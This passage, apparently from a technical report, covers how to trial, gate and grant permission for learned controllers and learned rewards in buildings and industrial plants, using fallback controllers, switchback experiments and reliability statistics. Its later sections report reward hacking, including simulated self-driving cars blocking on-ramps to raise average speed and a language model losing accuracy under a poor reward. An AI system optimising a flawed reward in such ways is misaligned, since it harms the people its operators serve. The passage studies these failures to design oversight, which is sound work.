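In the cooling trials by Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, the old controller took over when the agent broke a constraint by more than a tolerated amount or failed to produce an action. The agent had to respect 59 constraints on its actions and 24 on sensor readings, and these sometimes conflicted, leaving it no permitted action. Either company involved could also switch the agent off by hand. After a manual shutdown, staff at the building-controls company had to flip a switch before it could resume.

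Letting the planner resume automatically is convenient but can hide a bad reward. Suppose the planner warms a room until it reaches the limit, the baseline controller cools it, and the planner starts again. If this happens every hour, the room never gets dangerously hot, but the planner fails each time. During a first trial, a person should restart the planner, and the number of handovers to the baseline controller should count as an outcome.

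Engineers should measure the baseline controller before they choose the thresholds. Ali and colleagues' software withdraws control from the policy when the measured violation rate reaches 60%. In one of their simulated comparisons, comfort violations fell from 57.4%, apparently the rate under the historical control, to 42.3%. If so, their definition of a violation is strict, which makes the 60% threshold less lenient than it sounds, and a threshold of 10% would stop the baseline controller too.

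### Alternating between controllers

Energy savings after a planner is switched on may come from milder weather, so the trial needs a comparison under similar conditions. Luo, Paduraru and colleagues alternated daily between their agent and the old controller in three-month trials at a university and at a building with shops, restaurants, apartments and a clinic. The hand-written reward was the negative of the chiller plant's energy use, and the agent used a learned network to predict future energy use. The agent saved about 9% of energy at one site and 13% at the other.

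Daily alternation works well with weekly schedules. A week has an odd number of days, so a controller that runs on Monday this week will not run on Monday next week. Over two weeks, each controller runs once on each day of the week.

The previous day's controller can still affect today's readings, a problem called carry-over. Suppose two controllers would eventually hold a room at different temperatures, and after each switch the gap to the new temperature shrinks as $e^{-t/\tau}$. If each period lasts $T$ hours and the engineers discard the first $b$ hours, the measured difference is the following fraction of the true one:

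$$1 - \frac{2\tau}{T-b}\cdot\frac{e^{-b/\tau} - e^{-T/\tau}}{1 + e^{-T/\tau}}.$$

For a building with $\tau = 4$ hours, this gives:

| Time between switches | Discarded after each switch | Share of the true difference measured |
|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | Nothing | 8% |
| 24 hours | Nothing | 67% |
| 24 hours | 2 hours | 78% |
| 24 hours | 12 hours | 97% |

Frequent switching can make a large effect, good or bad, almost disappear. Luo, Paduraru and colleagues discarded the first two hours of data after each handover. That may be enough for a chiller plant, whose water temperatures change quickly, but too little for a building with heavy walls.

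Statisticians call trials that alternate in this way switchback experiments. *Switchback Experiments under Geometric Mixing* (2022) shows that, without discarding data, the error in these experiments cannot shrink faster than $1/\sqrt[3]{n}$ over $n$ time periods, so halving it takes at least eight times as much data. Discarding the data from a fixed interval after each switch lets the error shrink as $\sqrt{\log n / n}$, so halving it takes only a little more than four times as much.

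Discarding data does not fix every kind of carry-over. Suppose the planner saves 50 kWh on its day by letting the walls warm up, and the baseline controller uses an extra 50 kWh to cool them the next morning. The measured difference between the two days is 100 kWh, although the planner has only shifted 50 kWh of cooling to the next day. Discarding that morning's data still leaves a false saving of 50 kWh. Longer periods reduce the error per day, and engineers can detect the carry-over from temperatures logged at each handover.

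Longer periods also mean fewer switches, so differences in weather are less likely to average out. The best design depends on how large the carry-over is and how strongly errors are correlated over time, according to *Unraveling the Interplay between Carryover Effects and Reward Autocorrelations in Switchback Experiments* (Wen, Shi and colleagues, 2024). *Design and Analysis of Switchback Experiments* (2020) proposes a series of trials to find out how long carry-over lasts. The office engineers could start by switching once and timing how long the desk temperatures take to settle.

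### Matching for weather and load

Even when the controllers alternate, one may get more hot days. Luo, Paduraru and colleagues therefore grouped the hours by outdoor temperature and cooling load, compared the controllers within each group, and averaged the differences, weighting each group by the time the plant spent in it.

Suppose the office trial gives these results, with 60% of the planner's hours and 40% of the baseline controller's hours in cool weather.

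| Weather | Planner, kWh per hour | Baseline, kWh per hour | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cool | 90 | 100 | 10% |
| Hot | 190 | 200 | 5% |
| All recorded hours | 130 | 160 | 19% |

If cool and hot hours are equally common over the whole trial, the matched saving is 7.5%. Most of the raw 19% saving comes from the planner having run in easier weather.

Engineers should match only on conditions that the controller cannot change, such as outdoor temperature. Matching on cooling load is riskier in the office, because a planner that overcools rooms raises the load itself, and the matching would then hide the waste.

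They should also count each day's data toward the controller they assigned to that day, even if the fallback controller took over at noon. Otherwise, the results for a planner that fails on every hot day would include only its easy days.

### Other comparisons

Two controllers can run at the same time if the equipment allows it. Langner, Kovačević and colleagues tested heating controllers in three identical buildings, which gave every controller the same weather and avoided carry-over (*Experimental evaluation of model predictive control and fuzzy logic control*). Few operators have identical buildings, but a site with several similar units can switch each one between controllers on a different schedule. *Robust and efficient multiple-unit switchback experimentation* (2025) develops balanced designs of this kind that account for carry-over.

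Units in one building affect each other. If the planner cools its rooms less, heat can flow into neighbouring rooms, where the baseline controller has to remove it. The planner then looks better than it is, because the baseline it is compared with uses more energy. *Small HVAC Control Demonstrations in Larger Buildings Often Overestimate Savings* (2026) warns of such overestimates in its title, and heat flow between rooms is one plausible cause. Savings measured in one unit should therefore not be multiplied by the number of units in the building.

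Another option is to predict how much energy the baseline controller would have used. Ali and colleagues fitted a regression of energy use on weather, using days when the old controller ran a second hotel. It predicted total energy use over 46 held-out days to within 0.07%, although daily errors were much larger and partly cancelled out. But the hotel used 26% more energy in December 2025 than a year earlier for the same peak heat and humidity, and the regression failed its test for bias on that period. A change of that size would hide a 10% saving, so alternation is safer where possible.

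Comparison with past performance is weaker still. Gamble and Gao report that Google's improvement over its historical baseline grew from 12% to around 30% in nine months. Their measure adjusts for the amount of cooling, but equipment and operating practices may also have changed in that time.

### When the plant reverses a simulated result

*The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (Lademann, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) analyses a trial in a research factory in Darmstadt. A policy controlled a boiler, a heat store and two units that generate both heat and electricity. Its hand-written reward was a weighted sum of operating costs and penalties, including penalties for off-target supply temperatures and frequent starts. The team trained the policy in a simulator that matched measured total electricity and gas use over two days to within 6%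 and 5%, respectively.

| Measure | Simulation, rules | Simulation, policy | Factory, rules | Factory, policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating cost, cents per kWh | 8.8 | 7.2 | 8.3 | 8.6 |
| Supply temperature below target, K | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 3.5 |
| Energy efficiency | 69.7% | 72.1% | 74.7% | 72.4% |
| CO₂, grams per kWh | 266.2 | 242.3 | 279.6 | 275.8 |
| Total reward | −1,839 | −1,345 | −95 | −297 |

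The simulated comparison covered 90 days, while the factory trial lasted three. In simulation, the policy beat the old rules on cost, supply temperature, efficiency and emissions. In the factory, it kept only a small advantage in emissions, and its supply temperature fell short by more than three times as much as under the rules. The size of the loss is uncertain because the trial was short and the two controllers started from different storage temperatures. The result is still a good reason not to approve a controller from simulation alone, even when the simulator reproduces total energy use well.

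As a safeguard in the trial, the rules took over from the policy when the temperature in the buffer tank left its permitted range, until the temperature recovered. Lademann and colleagues kept these fallback periods in the evaluation, so the temperature measure includes the failures. The accompanying data, *Supplementary Material Real-World Benchmarking of Control Strategies in an Industrial Energy System*, also include a monitoring log, recorded at one-minute intervals and separate from the controller's own log. A separate log matters even more with a learned reward, because a fault in the reward's inputs could otherwise corrupt the data needed to show that the reward is wrong.

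The ARGOS trials compared controllers under more equal conditions. The controllers decide how much data to analyze and how often to update the results, so the engineers can replay the same requests for each controller. The reward is hand-written and combines analysis quality with penalties for cost and for using scarce resources.

In a controlled stage, Mateos-Bravo and colleagues froze the trained policies and tested them on new random seeds and a new load pattern. Policies trained with PPO and with DQN, another standard algorithm, beat a fixed middle setting on every seed. On average they did worse than a simple rule that lowered quality when resources ran short, but they did much better than it under sustained pressure.

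The live stage consisted of 30 half-hour trials with 62,976 decisions. It compared the two policies only with the fixed middle setting, so it doesn't show whether they would also beat the simple rule. The table gives the average gain in reward per decision, with 95% intervals, and the number of times results arrived later than the customer's contract allowed.

| Load and policy | Gain over the fixed setting | Late results |
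|---|---|---|
| Normal, DQN | 0.221 (0.112 to 0.330) | 0 |
| Normal, PPO | 0.163 (0.110 to 0.216) | 0 |
| Overload, DQN | 0.052 (−0.067 to 0.172) | 3 |
| Overload, PPO | 0.110 (0.039 to 0.180) | 18 |

The fixed setting produced no late results. Under overload, PPO had the more reliable gain in reward but also the most late results, though these affected only 0.12% of its decisions. Counting late results separately revealed this. The overload trials also differed from training, where each policy had handled one request at a time, because nine or ten requests competed for resources on the live cluster.

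### The longer trial

A trial of a few days can detect faulty inputs and a poor simulator. Other failures take longer to appear because people and equipment need time to respond. If the office planner sends colder air, the people nearest the vent may cover it with tape. Less air then flows through that vent, rooms further along the duct receive more, and the reward model scores a building that no longer matches its training data. The engineers should inspect vents, windows and desk fans during the trial and ask occupants what they have changed. They should not tell occupants which controller is running, because that could affect their answers.

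Lademann and colleagues warn that operators may not accept a policy that behaves very differently from the familiar rules, even if it performs well. Their policy kept switching the heat store between charging and discharging and never used the second heat and power unit. If operators often override the planner, it may have a real fault, or they may be rejecting good decisions because they are unfamiliar.

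Equipment wear is slower still. Luo, Paduraru and colleagues did not let their agent control the order in which chillers start, because that order could change only every few weeks. They also note that chillers lose performance over months or years as dirt and scale build up. The office engineers can watch early signs such as compressor starts per day, but these are only proxies for wear, since a planner might start the compressor less often but run it harder each time.

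Weather limits what even a three-month trial can show. The two cooling trials ran between warmer and cooler seasons, and the savings were larger in cool weather and at low load. Luo, Paduraru and colleagues suggest that on hot days the equipment runs near full capacity, which leaves less to optimise. A full summer might therefore give a smaller saving than the trial average. Their agent also retrained every day and received software fixes during the trial, so the results come from a changing system. When a trial serves as a gate, the office engineers should freeze the reward and the planner, and restart the comparison if they change either.

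The trial will usually miss rare events, such as a chiller failing during a heatwave. Engineers can rehearse some of these by switching equipment off under supervision, but not combinations that nobody has thought of. The trial length needed for a given failure rate has to be calculated separately.

The trial also cannot show what stronger optimisation would do. The planner did a limited search and could move the supply temperature by only 1 °C, while policy optimisation may find actions far outside that range. The log of requested actions gives some warning. If the planner requested the coldest allowed temperature most afternoons, the reward favours colder temperatures that the trial never tested, and a policy trained on that reward will probably try them.

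## How much evidence each gate needs

A gate can give more influence to a reward that will cause harm (a false pass) or hold back one that would have worked (a false rejection). More evidence makes both mistakes rarer, but testing takes time and money, so engineers have to decide in advance how much is enough.

### What each mistake costs

Let $P_{\text{bad}}$ be the probability, given the evidence so far, that the reward is bad. Let $C_{\text{FP}}$ be the cost of a false pass and $C_{\text{FR}}$ the cost of a false rejection. Approving the reward costs $P_{\text{bad}}\,C_{\text{FP}}$ on average, and rejecting it costs $(1-P_{\text{bad}})\,C_{\text{FR}}$. Approval is therefore cheaper when

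$$P_{\text{bad}} < \frac{C_{\text{FR}}}{C_{\text{FP}} + C_{\text{FR}}}.$$

Later gates need much more evidence than early ones because a false pass does more harm relative to a false rejection. Before shadow scoring in the office, both errors waste some engineering time. If they waste about the same amount, a 50% risk that the reward is bad is acceptable. If letting a bad reward control an air-handling unit is 19 times as harmful as delaying a good one, the acceptable risk falls to 5%. At a ratio of 99, which might be realistic for policy optimisation, it is 1%.

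$P_{\text{bad}}$ also depends on the fraction of candidates that are bad. Suppose a team submits 90 bad rewards and 10 good ones to a gate that passes 5% of bad rewards and 90% of good ones. On average, the gate passes 4.5 bad rewards and 9 good ones, so a third of the approved rewards are bad.

### Trials without failures

If each run fails independently with probability $p$, the chance of $n$ clean runs is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper limit on the failure rate is the value of $p$ that would produce such a clean record only 5% of the time:

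$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

The approximation works because $\ln 0.05$ is very close to −3. By the exact formula, 299 clean runs support a failure rate below 1%, but 30 clean days support only a rate below 9.5%. A 60-day trial that alternates daily between controllers gives the planner just 30 days.

Drug-safety specialists use the same "rule of three" when a trial finds no cases of a feared side effect. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, the rule also applies to subgroups, such as an age group. This matters in the office because the main failure class occurs only on hot afternoons. If six of the 30 clean days were hot, the upper limit for hot days is 39%.

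*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* recommends a formula that allows other confidence levels. Replacing 0.05 with 0.01 in the expression above gives a 99% limit of 14.2% after 30 clean days, and replacing it with 0.20 gives an 80% limit of 5.2%. A gate where a false pass does little harm could reasonably use the 80% level.

Requiring zero failures also causes false rejections. A controller that fails in 0.2% of runs has a fifth of the failure rate allowed by a 1% limit, yet it has a 45% chance of failing at least once in 299 runs. A gate that allows one failure in 473 runs protects equally well against a 1% failure rate and would reject this controller only 24% of the time. The engineers have to choose the number of permitted failures before the trial starts.

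### Whether the test would have noticed

A clean record may mean only that nobody detected the failures. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises asking how thorough the detection was, as well as how many people a study followed and for how long. A month with no recorded cool-sensor failure is worthless as evidence if the room has no desk logger to detect one.

The records should also distinguish between types of failure. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, studied logs that record when a safety monitor failed but not whether it missed a danger or raised a false alarm. Even cautious use of such logs could support dangerously optimistic claims.

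They also discuss how to judge whether a monitor's intervention was necessary. If a monitor brakes a car and nothing bad happens, someone has to work out what would have happened otherwise. The office engineers face the same question whenever the fallback controller takes over. They could replay the day in the building simulator without the takeover, but the answer would depend on the simulator's accuracy.

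*Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) describes how to reweight tests when their conditions differ from those in normal use. Suppose 100 of 200 simulated office days are hot, and ten of the hot days fail while all the other days pass. The raw failure rate is 5%, but if only a tenth of real days are hot, the weighted rate is $0.1 \times 10\% = 1\%$.

### Why consecutive days are not independent

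Consecutive days of testing provide less evidence than the same number of independent tests because conditions carry over from one day to the next. A heatwave lasts several days, walls store heat overnight, and tape over a vent stays there until someone removes it. If Monday goes well, Tuesday is likely to go well for the same reasons.

Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, use a model that makes this loss measurable. Let $x$ be the overall failure rate and $\lambda$ the probability that another failure follows a failure. The chance of $n$ clean runs is then

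$$L = (1-x)\left(1 - \frac{(1-\lambda)\,x}{1-x}\right)^{n-1}.$$

If $\lambda = x$, the runs are independent and this reduces to $(1-x)^n$. Setting $L = 0.05$ gives the limits below.

| Chance that a bad day follows a bad day | 95% limit after 30 clean days | Clean days needed to support a rate below 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Same as after a good day | 9.5% | 299 |
| 50% | 15.7% | 591 |
| 80% | 30% | About 1,480 |
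| 100% | 95% | No number is enough |

In the last row, every day repeats the first day's result, so 30 days count as one test. The engineers will rarely know $\lambda$, but they can try several values. They can also count each spell of hot weather as a single test. Five spells without a failure support only the claim that the failure rate is below 45%.

A companion paper, *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022), finds that extra clean runs can eventually reduce confidence. A very long clean record might mean that the software is reliable, or that the tests were too easy or failures went undetected. If an assessor allows for flawed testing from the start and doesn't believe the software could be fault-free, worst-case confidence rises at first and then falls. The analysis is deliberately pessimistic, so it doesn't predict what a typical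 assessor should conclude, but it is still a reason to spend part of the test budget on varied conditions and deliberate faults instead of a longer run of similar days.

### Retries and repeated looks

Suppose a gate passes 5% of bad rewards. If a team submits one bad reward, fails, submits another and keeps going, the chance that at least one of five passes is

$$1 - 0.95^5 = 23\%.$$

After 20 attempts it is 64%. These figures assume that the team does not improve the reward between attempts, though it may.

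The simplest correction divides the permitted chance of a false pass equally among the attempts. Keeping the total at or below 5% over five attempts allows 1% for each. Showing that the failure rate is below 1% then takes 459 clean runs instead of 299. The engineers must therefore set the number of attempts in advance and record every one, including any they abandon early.

Restarting a count is also a retry. If a gate requires 30 days in a row without a failure, a controller that fails on 9.5% of days has a 5% chance of passing in the first 30 days. If the count restarts after each failure, the controller will eventually pass, after about 200 days on average.

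Checking the results repeatedly causes a similar problem. *AnyRank* (2026) warns that stopping a trial whenever the results look good enough raises the rate of false positives unless the analysis corrects for it. For example, if two controllers use the same energy on average and engineers apply an ordinary 5% significance test after each of five equal batches of data, they will wrongly find a difference in about 14% of trials.

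Methods designed for checking results repeatedly avoid this and can still end a trial early. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) reports that combining such methods with measures more detailed than success or failure reduces the number of robot trials needed. In the office example, the more detailed measure would be each day's highest desk temperature, since a day that reached 25.9 °C is more worrying than one that stayed at 23 °C, although both count as clean.

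### Gates that miss the same faults

Two gates that each pass 20% of bad rewards seem to offer strong protection together. If their mistakes are independent, only $0.2 \times 0.2 = 4\%$ of bad rewards pass both. If both miss exactly the same ones, 20% pass both, and the second gate adds nothing. In general, with a correlation $\rho$ between their mistakes, the share is

$$0.04 + 0.16\,\rho,$$

so a correlation of 0.5 gives 12%.

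In the office, suppose the reward model fails only when the sensor is in a cool spot in a warm room. It can still pass both the held-out comparisons and a simulator that gives each room a single temperature, and running more of either test would not help. Temperature loggers on the desks reduce the error the two tests share because they measure differences within a room, which neither test includes.

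Engineers can estimate the overlap between the two gates' mistakes by submitting deliberately broken rewards to both. Suppose they make 50, and each gate passes 10. If the mistakes were independent, about two rewards would pass both gates. If eight do, the joint pass rate is 16% and the correlation is 0.75. This estimate is probably too low, because the engineers can break a reward only in ways they have thought of.

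### Bayesian approval from a limited number of runs

Several studies from 2026 propose rules for approving trained controllers. In *Bayesian Deployment Approval for Learned Landing Controllers under Finite Rollout Validation*, Jiang and Yang (2026) ask how likely it is that a controller meets its reliability requirement, which is a 95% chance of a safe landing. Their controllers land a vehicle in a simplified simulation, and a landing counts as safe only if position, speed, pitch and leg contact are all within limits.

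The calculation starts by treating every safe-landing rate $c$ between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After $S$ safe and $F$ unsafe landings, the probability density of $c$ is proportional to $c^S(1-c)^F$, which is a Beta distribution. The approval probability $q$ is the part of this distribution at or above 0.95. For $n$ clean runs it is

$$q = \int_{0.95}^{1} (n+1)\,c^n\,dc = 1 - 0.95^{\,n+1}.$$

The rule approves a controller when $q$ reaches 0.95, rejects it when $q$ falls to 0.05, and otherwise continues testing for up to 100 runs. It makes no decision before run 30. By this formula, 58 clean runs are enough for approval, compared with 59 under the zero-failure bound.

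Jiang and Yang applied the rule to 12 saved controllers. It rejected nine within 32 runs, approved one and left two undecided. One of the undecided controllers had landed safely in 95.7% of runs but had an approval probability of 0.57. A rule that only compared the success rate with 95% would have approved it. The approved controller had a success rate of 99% and an approval probability of 0.96. The paper reports that this controller's test stopped at run 74. That does not fit the stated rule, which should approve a controller at run 58 with no failures or at run 92 with one.

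Jiang and Yang did not repeat the procedure to measure how often it makes mistakes. For independent runs, the stated rule gives these figures:

| True chance of a safe landing | Chance of approval within 100 runs |
|---|---|
| 94% | 4% |
| Just below 95% | 8% |
| 97% | 28% |
| 99% | 79% |

A controller just short of the requirement passes 8% of the time because it can pass at either run 58 or run 92. False rejection is the larger problem, and Jiang and Yang leave its consequences to future work. A controller with a 97% success rate comfortably meets the requirement, but the rule usually fails to approve it within 100 runs.

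Under the same model, the probability that the next $m$ runs are clean after $n$ clean runs is $(n+1)/(n+m+1)$. After 58 clean runs, this probability is 95% for the next three runs but only 50% for the next 58. Salako and Muhammad mention earlier work by Bishop and colleagues that builds on this idea by limiting early exposure and extending it as safe operation accumulates. The office engineers could likewise approve a few days of control at a time.

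### DEPLOY-RL and the option to defer

*DEPLOY-RL* estimates risk from experience with many other policies. It starts with a "deployment contract", which specifies the mix of operating conditions, a maximum failure probability of 5%, a permitted error $\alpha$ of 10% and a fallback controller.

For each policy, the method searches a simulator for the boundary between safe and unsafe conditions, concentrating on the parts of the boundary that could change the decision. A small neural network then uses the results to predict the risk $\hat p$ that the policy is unsafe. To measure how reliable these predictions are, the method tests 500 other policies under randomly drawn contract conditions. Each safe policy gets an error score of 0, and each unsafe one gets $1-\hat p$, which is large when the network predicted a low risk. The 451st smallest score is the safety margin $m$.

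The rule deploys a policy if $\hat p + m \le 0.05$, rejects it if $\hat p > 0.05$, and otherwise defers to the fallback controller. With a margin of $m = 0.02$, it deploys a policy with a predicted risk of $\hat p = 0.02$, defers at 0.04 and rejects at 0.07.

This use of past errors is a form of conformal prediction. If the rule deploys an unsafe policy, that policy's predicted risk was at most $0.05 - m$, so its error score is at least $0.95 + m$, which is above the margin. If the new policy comes from the same source as the 500 calibration policies, its score exceeds the margin at most 10% of the time. The probability that a policy is both deployed and unsafe is therefore at most 10%.

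This guarantee is weaker than it may sound. If the rule deploys half of all policies, as many as 20% of the deployed ones could be unsafe. If fewer than 10% of all policies are unsafe, deploying every policy would satisfy the guarantee.

In simulations of a paper mill and a chemical plant, 4.4% of the policies that DEPLOY-RL deployed were unsafe, compared with 8.6% for the best alternative. DEPLOY-RL reached a definite decision on 88.6% of policies. Removing the option to defer raised the share of unsafe deployments to 16.4%, which is good evidence for including deferral as a third outcome.

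The share rose to 7.2% when 10% of the operating conditions differed from the contract and to 19.4% when 30% did. Regular recalibration reduced the 19.4% to 9.2%. The guarantee also fails if engineers train many policies and submit only the one that looks best, as most teams would, because that policy no longer comes from the same source as the calibration set.

### Validation independent of training

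Both of these methods depend on correct labels for success and failure. *Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers* (Chandra Shekar, Arab and Yi, 2026) shows what can happen when the test uses the same conditions and objective as training. The controller performs a J-turn, in which a reversing car spins 180° and drives off forwards. Its developers had reported 90.11% success on dry asphalt from one starting state. The training objective penalised collisions, jerky motion and error in the final heading, but did not include whether the car had stopped sliding.

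The validation used 1,152 combinations of weather, starting state, switching thresholds and settings that should not matter, such as time of day. To pass, the car had to turn within 10° of 180° during the manoeuvre itself and barely spin or slide in the last half second. The controller completed the turn in 18.7% of trials and met both requirements in 16.9%, so most of the drop came from the new conditions.

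The stricter criterion mattered more for choosing settings. The simulator's built-in score allowed an error of 25° and kept measuring after the manoeuvre had ended. One pair of thresholds ranked best under this score, with 54.2% success, but none of its 96 trials completed the turn under the stricter independent test. The car stopped short and reached the required heading only by coasting afterwards. Running more trials under the built-in score would have increased confidence in the worst setting.

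The 16.9% figure does not estimate success on real roads, because the grid gives every combination equal weight and some of the variation comes from changing the controller's own thresholds. The real-vehicle evidence is two successful low-speed turns. Whether it was day or night should not have mattered in the test, and success was 16.8% by day and 17.0% by night. This suggests that the test itself did not create the other differences.

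An adaptive search found 181 of the 195 accepted trials in 631 runs. Such a search is efficient for mapping where a controller fails, but its runs are not a random sample, so engineers cannot use them in the zero-failure formula.

### From approving a policy to approving a reward

| Approach | Evidence it needs | Question it answers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and Yang | Up to 100 independent runs of one controller | How likely is this controller to meet the requirement? | Correlated runs or unrealistic conditions |
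| *DEPLOY-RL* | 500 labelled policies and a simulator | How often will the procedure deploy an unsafe policy? | Candidates unlike the calibration policies |
| Chandra Shekar and colleagues | Broad test conditions and separate success criteria | Does success survive outside the training set-up? | No estimate of the failure rate in use |

Unlike a fixed policy, a reward has no definite failure rate under given operating conditions, because the result also depends on how strongly the reward is optimised. So neither the 100 ranked pairs used to calibrate the planner nor a live trial without failures can give a failure rate for policies trained on that reward.

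For policy optimisation, one test is a complete training run followed by an evaluation of the resulting policy. If eight training runs with different random seeds all produce acceptable policies, the 95% upper limit on the chance of a bad one is 31%. Lowering that limit to 5% takes 59 runs, all producing acceptable policies. Thousands of evaluation episodes can measure each policy precisely, but they do not increase the number of training runs. These limits apply only to the simulator, algorithm and amount of training used in the runs.

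The Bayesian rule carries over easily if engineers count training runs this way. DEPLOY-RL's calibration is much harder to copy because it requires hundreds of reward models and at least one policy trained on each. Engineers could generate such a set in simulation by varying the labels and sensor faults, but they would have little reason to believe the real candidate came from the same distribution.

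Of the three, independent validation carries over most directly and may matter most for a learned reward. The office engineers already judge simulated policies by desk temperature and move the wall sensor. They should also test in weather that the labels did not cover, and change something irrelevant, such as the room number, to confirm that the result stays the same.

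## Granting and withdrawing permission for policy optimisation

Suppose the office planner has run one air-handling unit for a full summer and met every criterion, and the engineers now want to train a policy on the same comfort reward. The trial tested only the planner's limited search, and training can change the controller's behaviour far more than that search can.

### Why a passed live trial does not settle the matter

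Training changes a policy through many small updates, and their effects multiply. If each of 200 updates raises the odds of some action by 3%, no single update looks alarming, but the odds end up about 370 times as high. An action that the starting policy chose once in a thousand decisions would then be chosen about 27% of the time.

Small changes in the actions can also move the plant into a very different state, so limiting the change in each action does not limit where the plant ends up. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) shows this in a simulator of patients with type 1 diabetes, using a reward that puts too much weight on the price of insulin. One policy gives only slightly less insulin at each step than the starting policy, but typical glucose levels end up far outside the healthy range.

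Their traffic example is closer to a live trial that went well. A few self-driving cars regulate traffic among human drivers, the true objective is a short total commute, and the reward is average speed. In ordinary driving, higher average speed goes with shorter commutes, so the reward was reasonable for the behaviour that people had observed. Training then produced behaviour for which the reward was very bad. The cars blocked the on-ramps, which kept the motorway fast but left everyone on the ramps waiting.

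Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, optimised imperfect rewards in many small artificial environments, and in 19.3% of the experiments the true return rose and then fell. In their geometric explanation, a policy's return depends linearly on how often it takes each action in each state, so stronger optimisation pushes the policy towards a corner of the set of possible frequencies. This may raise the true return at first and lower it later, because the best corner under the learned reward may not be the best under the true reward. The 19.3% figure depends on how they generated the rewards, so it does not estimate how often this would happen in a cooling plant.

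### The contents of a permission

A permission states exactly what the engineers may train and when they have to stop. No known standard prescribes its format. The version below is a suggested format, filled in with hypothetical figures for the office.

| Item | Entry for the office |
|---|---|
| Reward | Comfort reward version 3, with its weights, inputs and scaling frozen |
| Starting policy | Version 1 of the network that imitates the baseline controller |
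| Place and amount of training | The building simulator only; up to ten runs of 5,000 simulated days, all of them reported |
| Rooms | Those where the wall sensor and the desk loggers stayed within 1 °C of each other during the live trial |
| Allowed actions | Supply-air temperature within 1 °C of the baseline controller's choice; no control over fresh air |
| Distance from the starting policy | Chi-squared divergence of at most 0.25, and no time in conditions that are missing from the logs |
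| Outcome measures | Desk temperatures, electricity use, compressor starts and the number of cool-sensor failures |
| Stop rules | Cool-sensor failures rise by more than one percentage point, or any other outcome measure is clearly worse at two checks in a row |
| Expiry | After six months or ten training runs, whichever comes first |
| Changes that void it | A refitted reward, a moved or replaced sensor, a new training algorithm, a new simulator version, or building work |
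| Withdrawal | The building manager or the lead engineer can withdraw it at any time |

The permission does not cover the room with the sensor under the vent, because the reward has already failed there. The engineers still count cool-sensor failures in the other rooms, where furniture or a new partition could cause the same problem.

Training on the plant itself would need a separate and stricter permission. A policy in training tries actions partly at random, so its mistakes would affect the equipment and the occupants. The office has a usable simulator, so there is little reason to take that risk.

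Permission to optimise a policy does not cover deploying it. The trained policy is a new controller and needs its own approval based on its failure rate, followed by a shadow period and a limited trial. If the engineers later withdraw the permission because the reward was bad, they should also suspend every policy trained under it, since the reward's errors remain in those policies. The permission record therefore has to list every policy trained under it.

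### Limiting the distance from the starting policy

Laidlaw and colleagues derive a bound that shows what a distance limit can achieve. Let $\pi_0$ be the starting policy and $\pi$ the trained one, and let $\mu_\pi(s,a)$ be the share of time that $\pi$ spends in state $s$ taking action $a$, with later steps counting for less. If the learned and true rewards have a correlation $r > 0$ under the starting policy, then

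$$\frac{J_R(\pi)-J_R(\pi_0)}{\sigma_R} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\left(\frac{J_{\hat R}(\pi)-J_{\hat R}(\pi_0)}{\sigma_{\hat R}} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right), \qquad \chi^2 = \sum_{s,a}\frac{\mu_\pi(s,a)^2}{\mu_{\pi_0}(s,a)} - 1.$$

Here $J$ is the average reward per step, again with later steps weighted less, and each $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of a reward under the starting policy. As in the bound for the planner, the guaranteed gain is the estimated gain minus an error that grows with distance.

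Suppose the correlation is 0.8, so $\sqrt{1-r^2} = 0.6$, and the starting policy spends 1% of its time in an unusual condition. The next table shows what happens if the trained policy is in that condition more often but otherwise behaves as before.

| New share of time | $\chi^2$ | Gain in learned reward needed before any true gain is certain |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.01 | 0.06 standard deviations |
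| 5% | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| 10% | 0.82 | 0.54 |
| 30% | 8.5 | 1.75 |

The limit of 0.25 in the office permission allows an increase from 1% to about 6%. If the trained policy spends any time in a condition that the starting policy never visits, the divergence is infinite and the bound provides no guarantee.

Engineers can estimate the divergence by counting visits in the same bins of outdoor temperature, airflow and room temperature that they used to map the logs. Binning hides differences within a bin, so the estimate is usually too low. It is therefore more useful for warning of a large divergence than for showing that the divergence is small.

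In their experiments, Laidlaw and colleagues subtracted from the reward a penalty for the distance between the two policies. They trained a second network to distinguish the policies' states and actions, and used its output to estimate that distance. The results below are median true returns over five training runs, with the best penalty strength for each method. Higher is better, and the figures for traffic and glucose are in thousands.

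| Training | Traffic | Glucose | Pandemic restrictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | −2.28 | −72.6 | −12.26 |
| Imperfect reward, no penalty | −57.38 | −599.0 | −29.57 |
| Penalty on differences in actions | −1.29 | −74.8 | −12.29 |
| Penalty on differences in states and actions | −1.15 | −47.6 | −11.17 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −43.4 | −2.65 |

The penalty on actions alone, the usual kind in language model training, prevented disaster in all three tasks but improved on the starting policy only in the traffic task. A penalty that also covered states worked better in all three. However, these rewards were hand-written, and Laidlaw and colleagues found the best penalty strength using the true return. An operator has to choose the strength using outcome measures in a simulator.

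A tight limit does not protect against a reward that is poor from the start. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), the Kullback–Leibler divergence of a language model trained on legal questions from its starting point rose only from 0.001 to 0.007 between steps 15 and 45. Its accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50% to 33%. The correlation $r$ between its learned and true rewards stayed near zero during training, and the bound then offers no useful guarantee at any distance. The engineers therefore need to estimate $r$ in the simulator before they choose a limit.

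A loose limit on divergence also gains less than one might expect. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) describes earlier work by Gao and colleagues, who used a large reward model in place of human judges and found that the true reward rose with the square root of the divergence and later declined. On the rising part of such a curve, doubling the gain takes four times the divergence.

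### Policies that respect the limits whatever the reward

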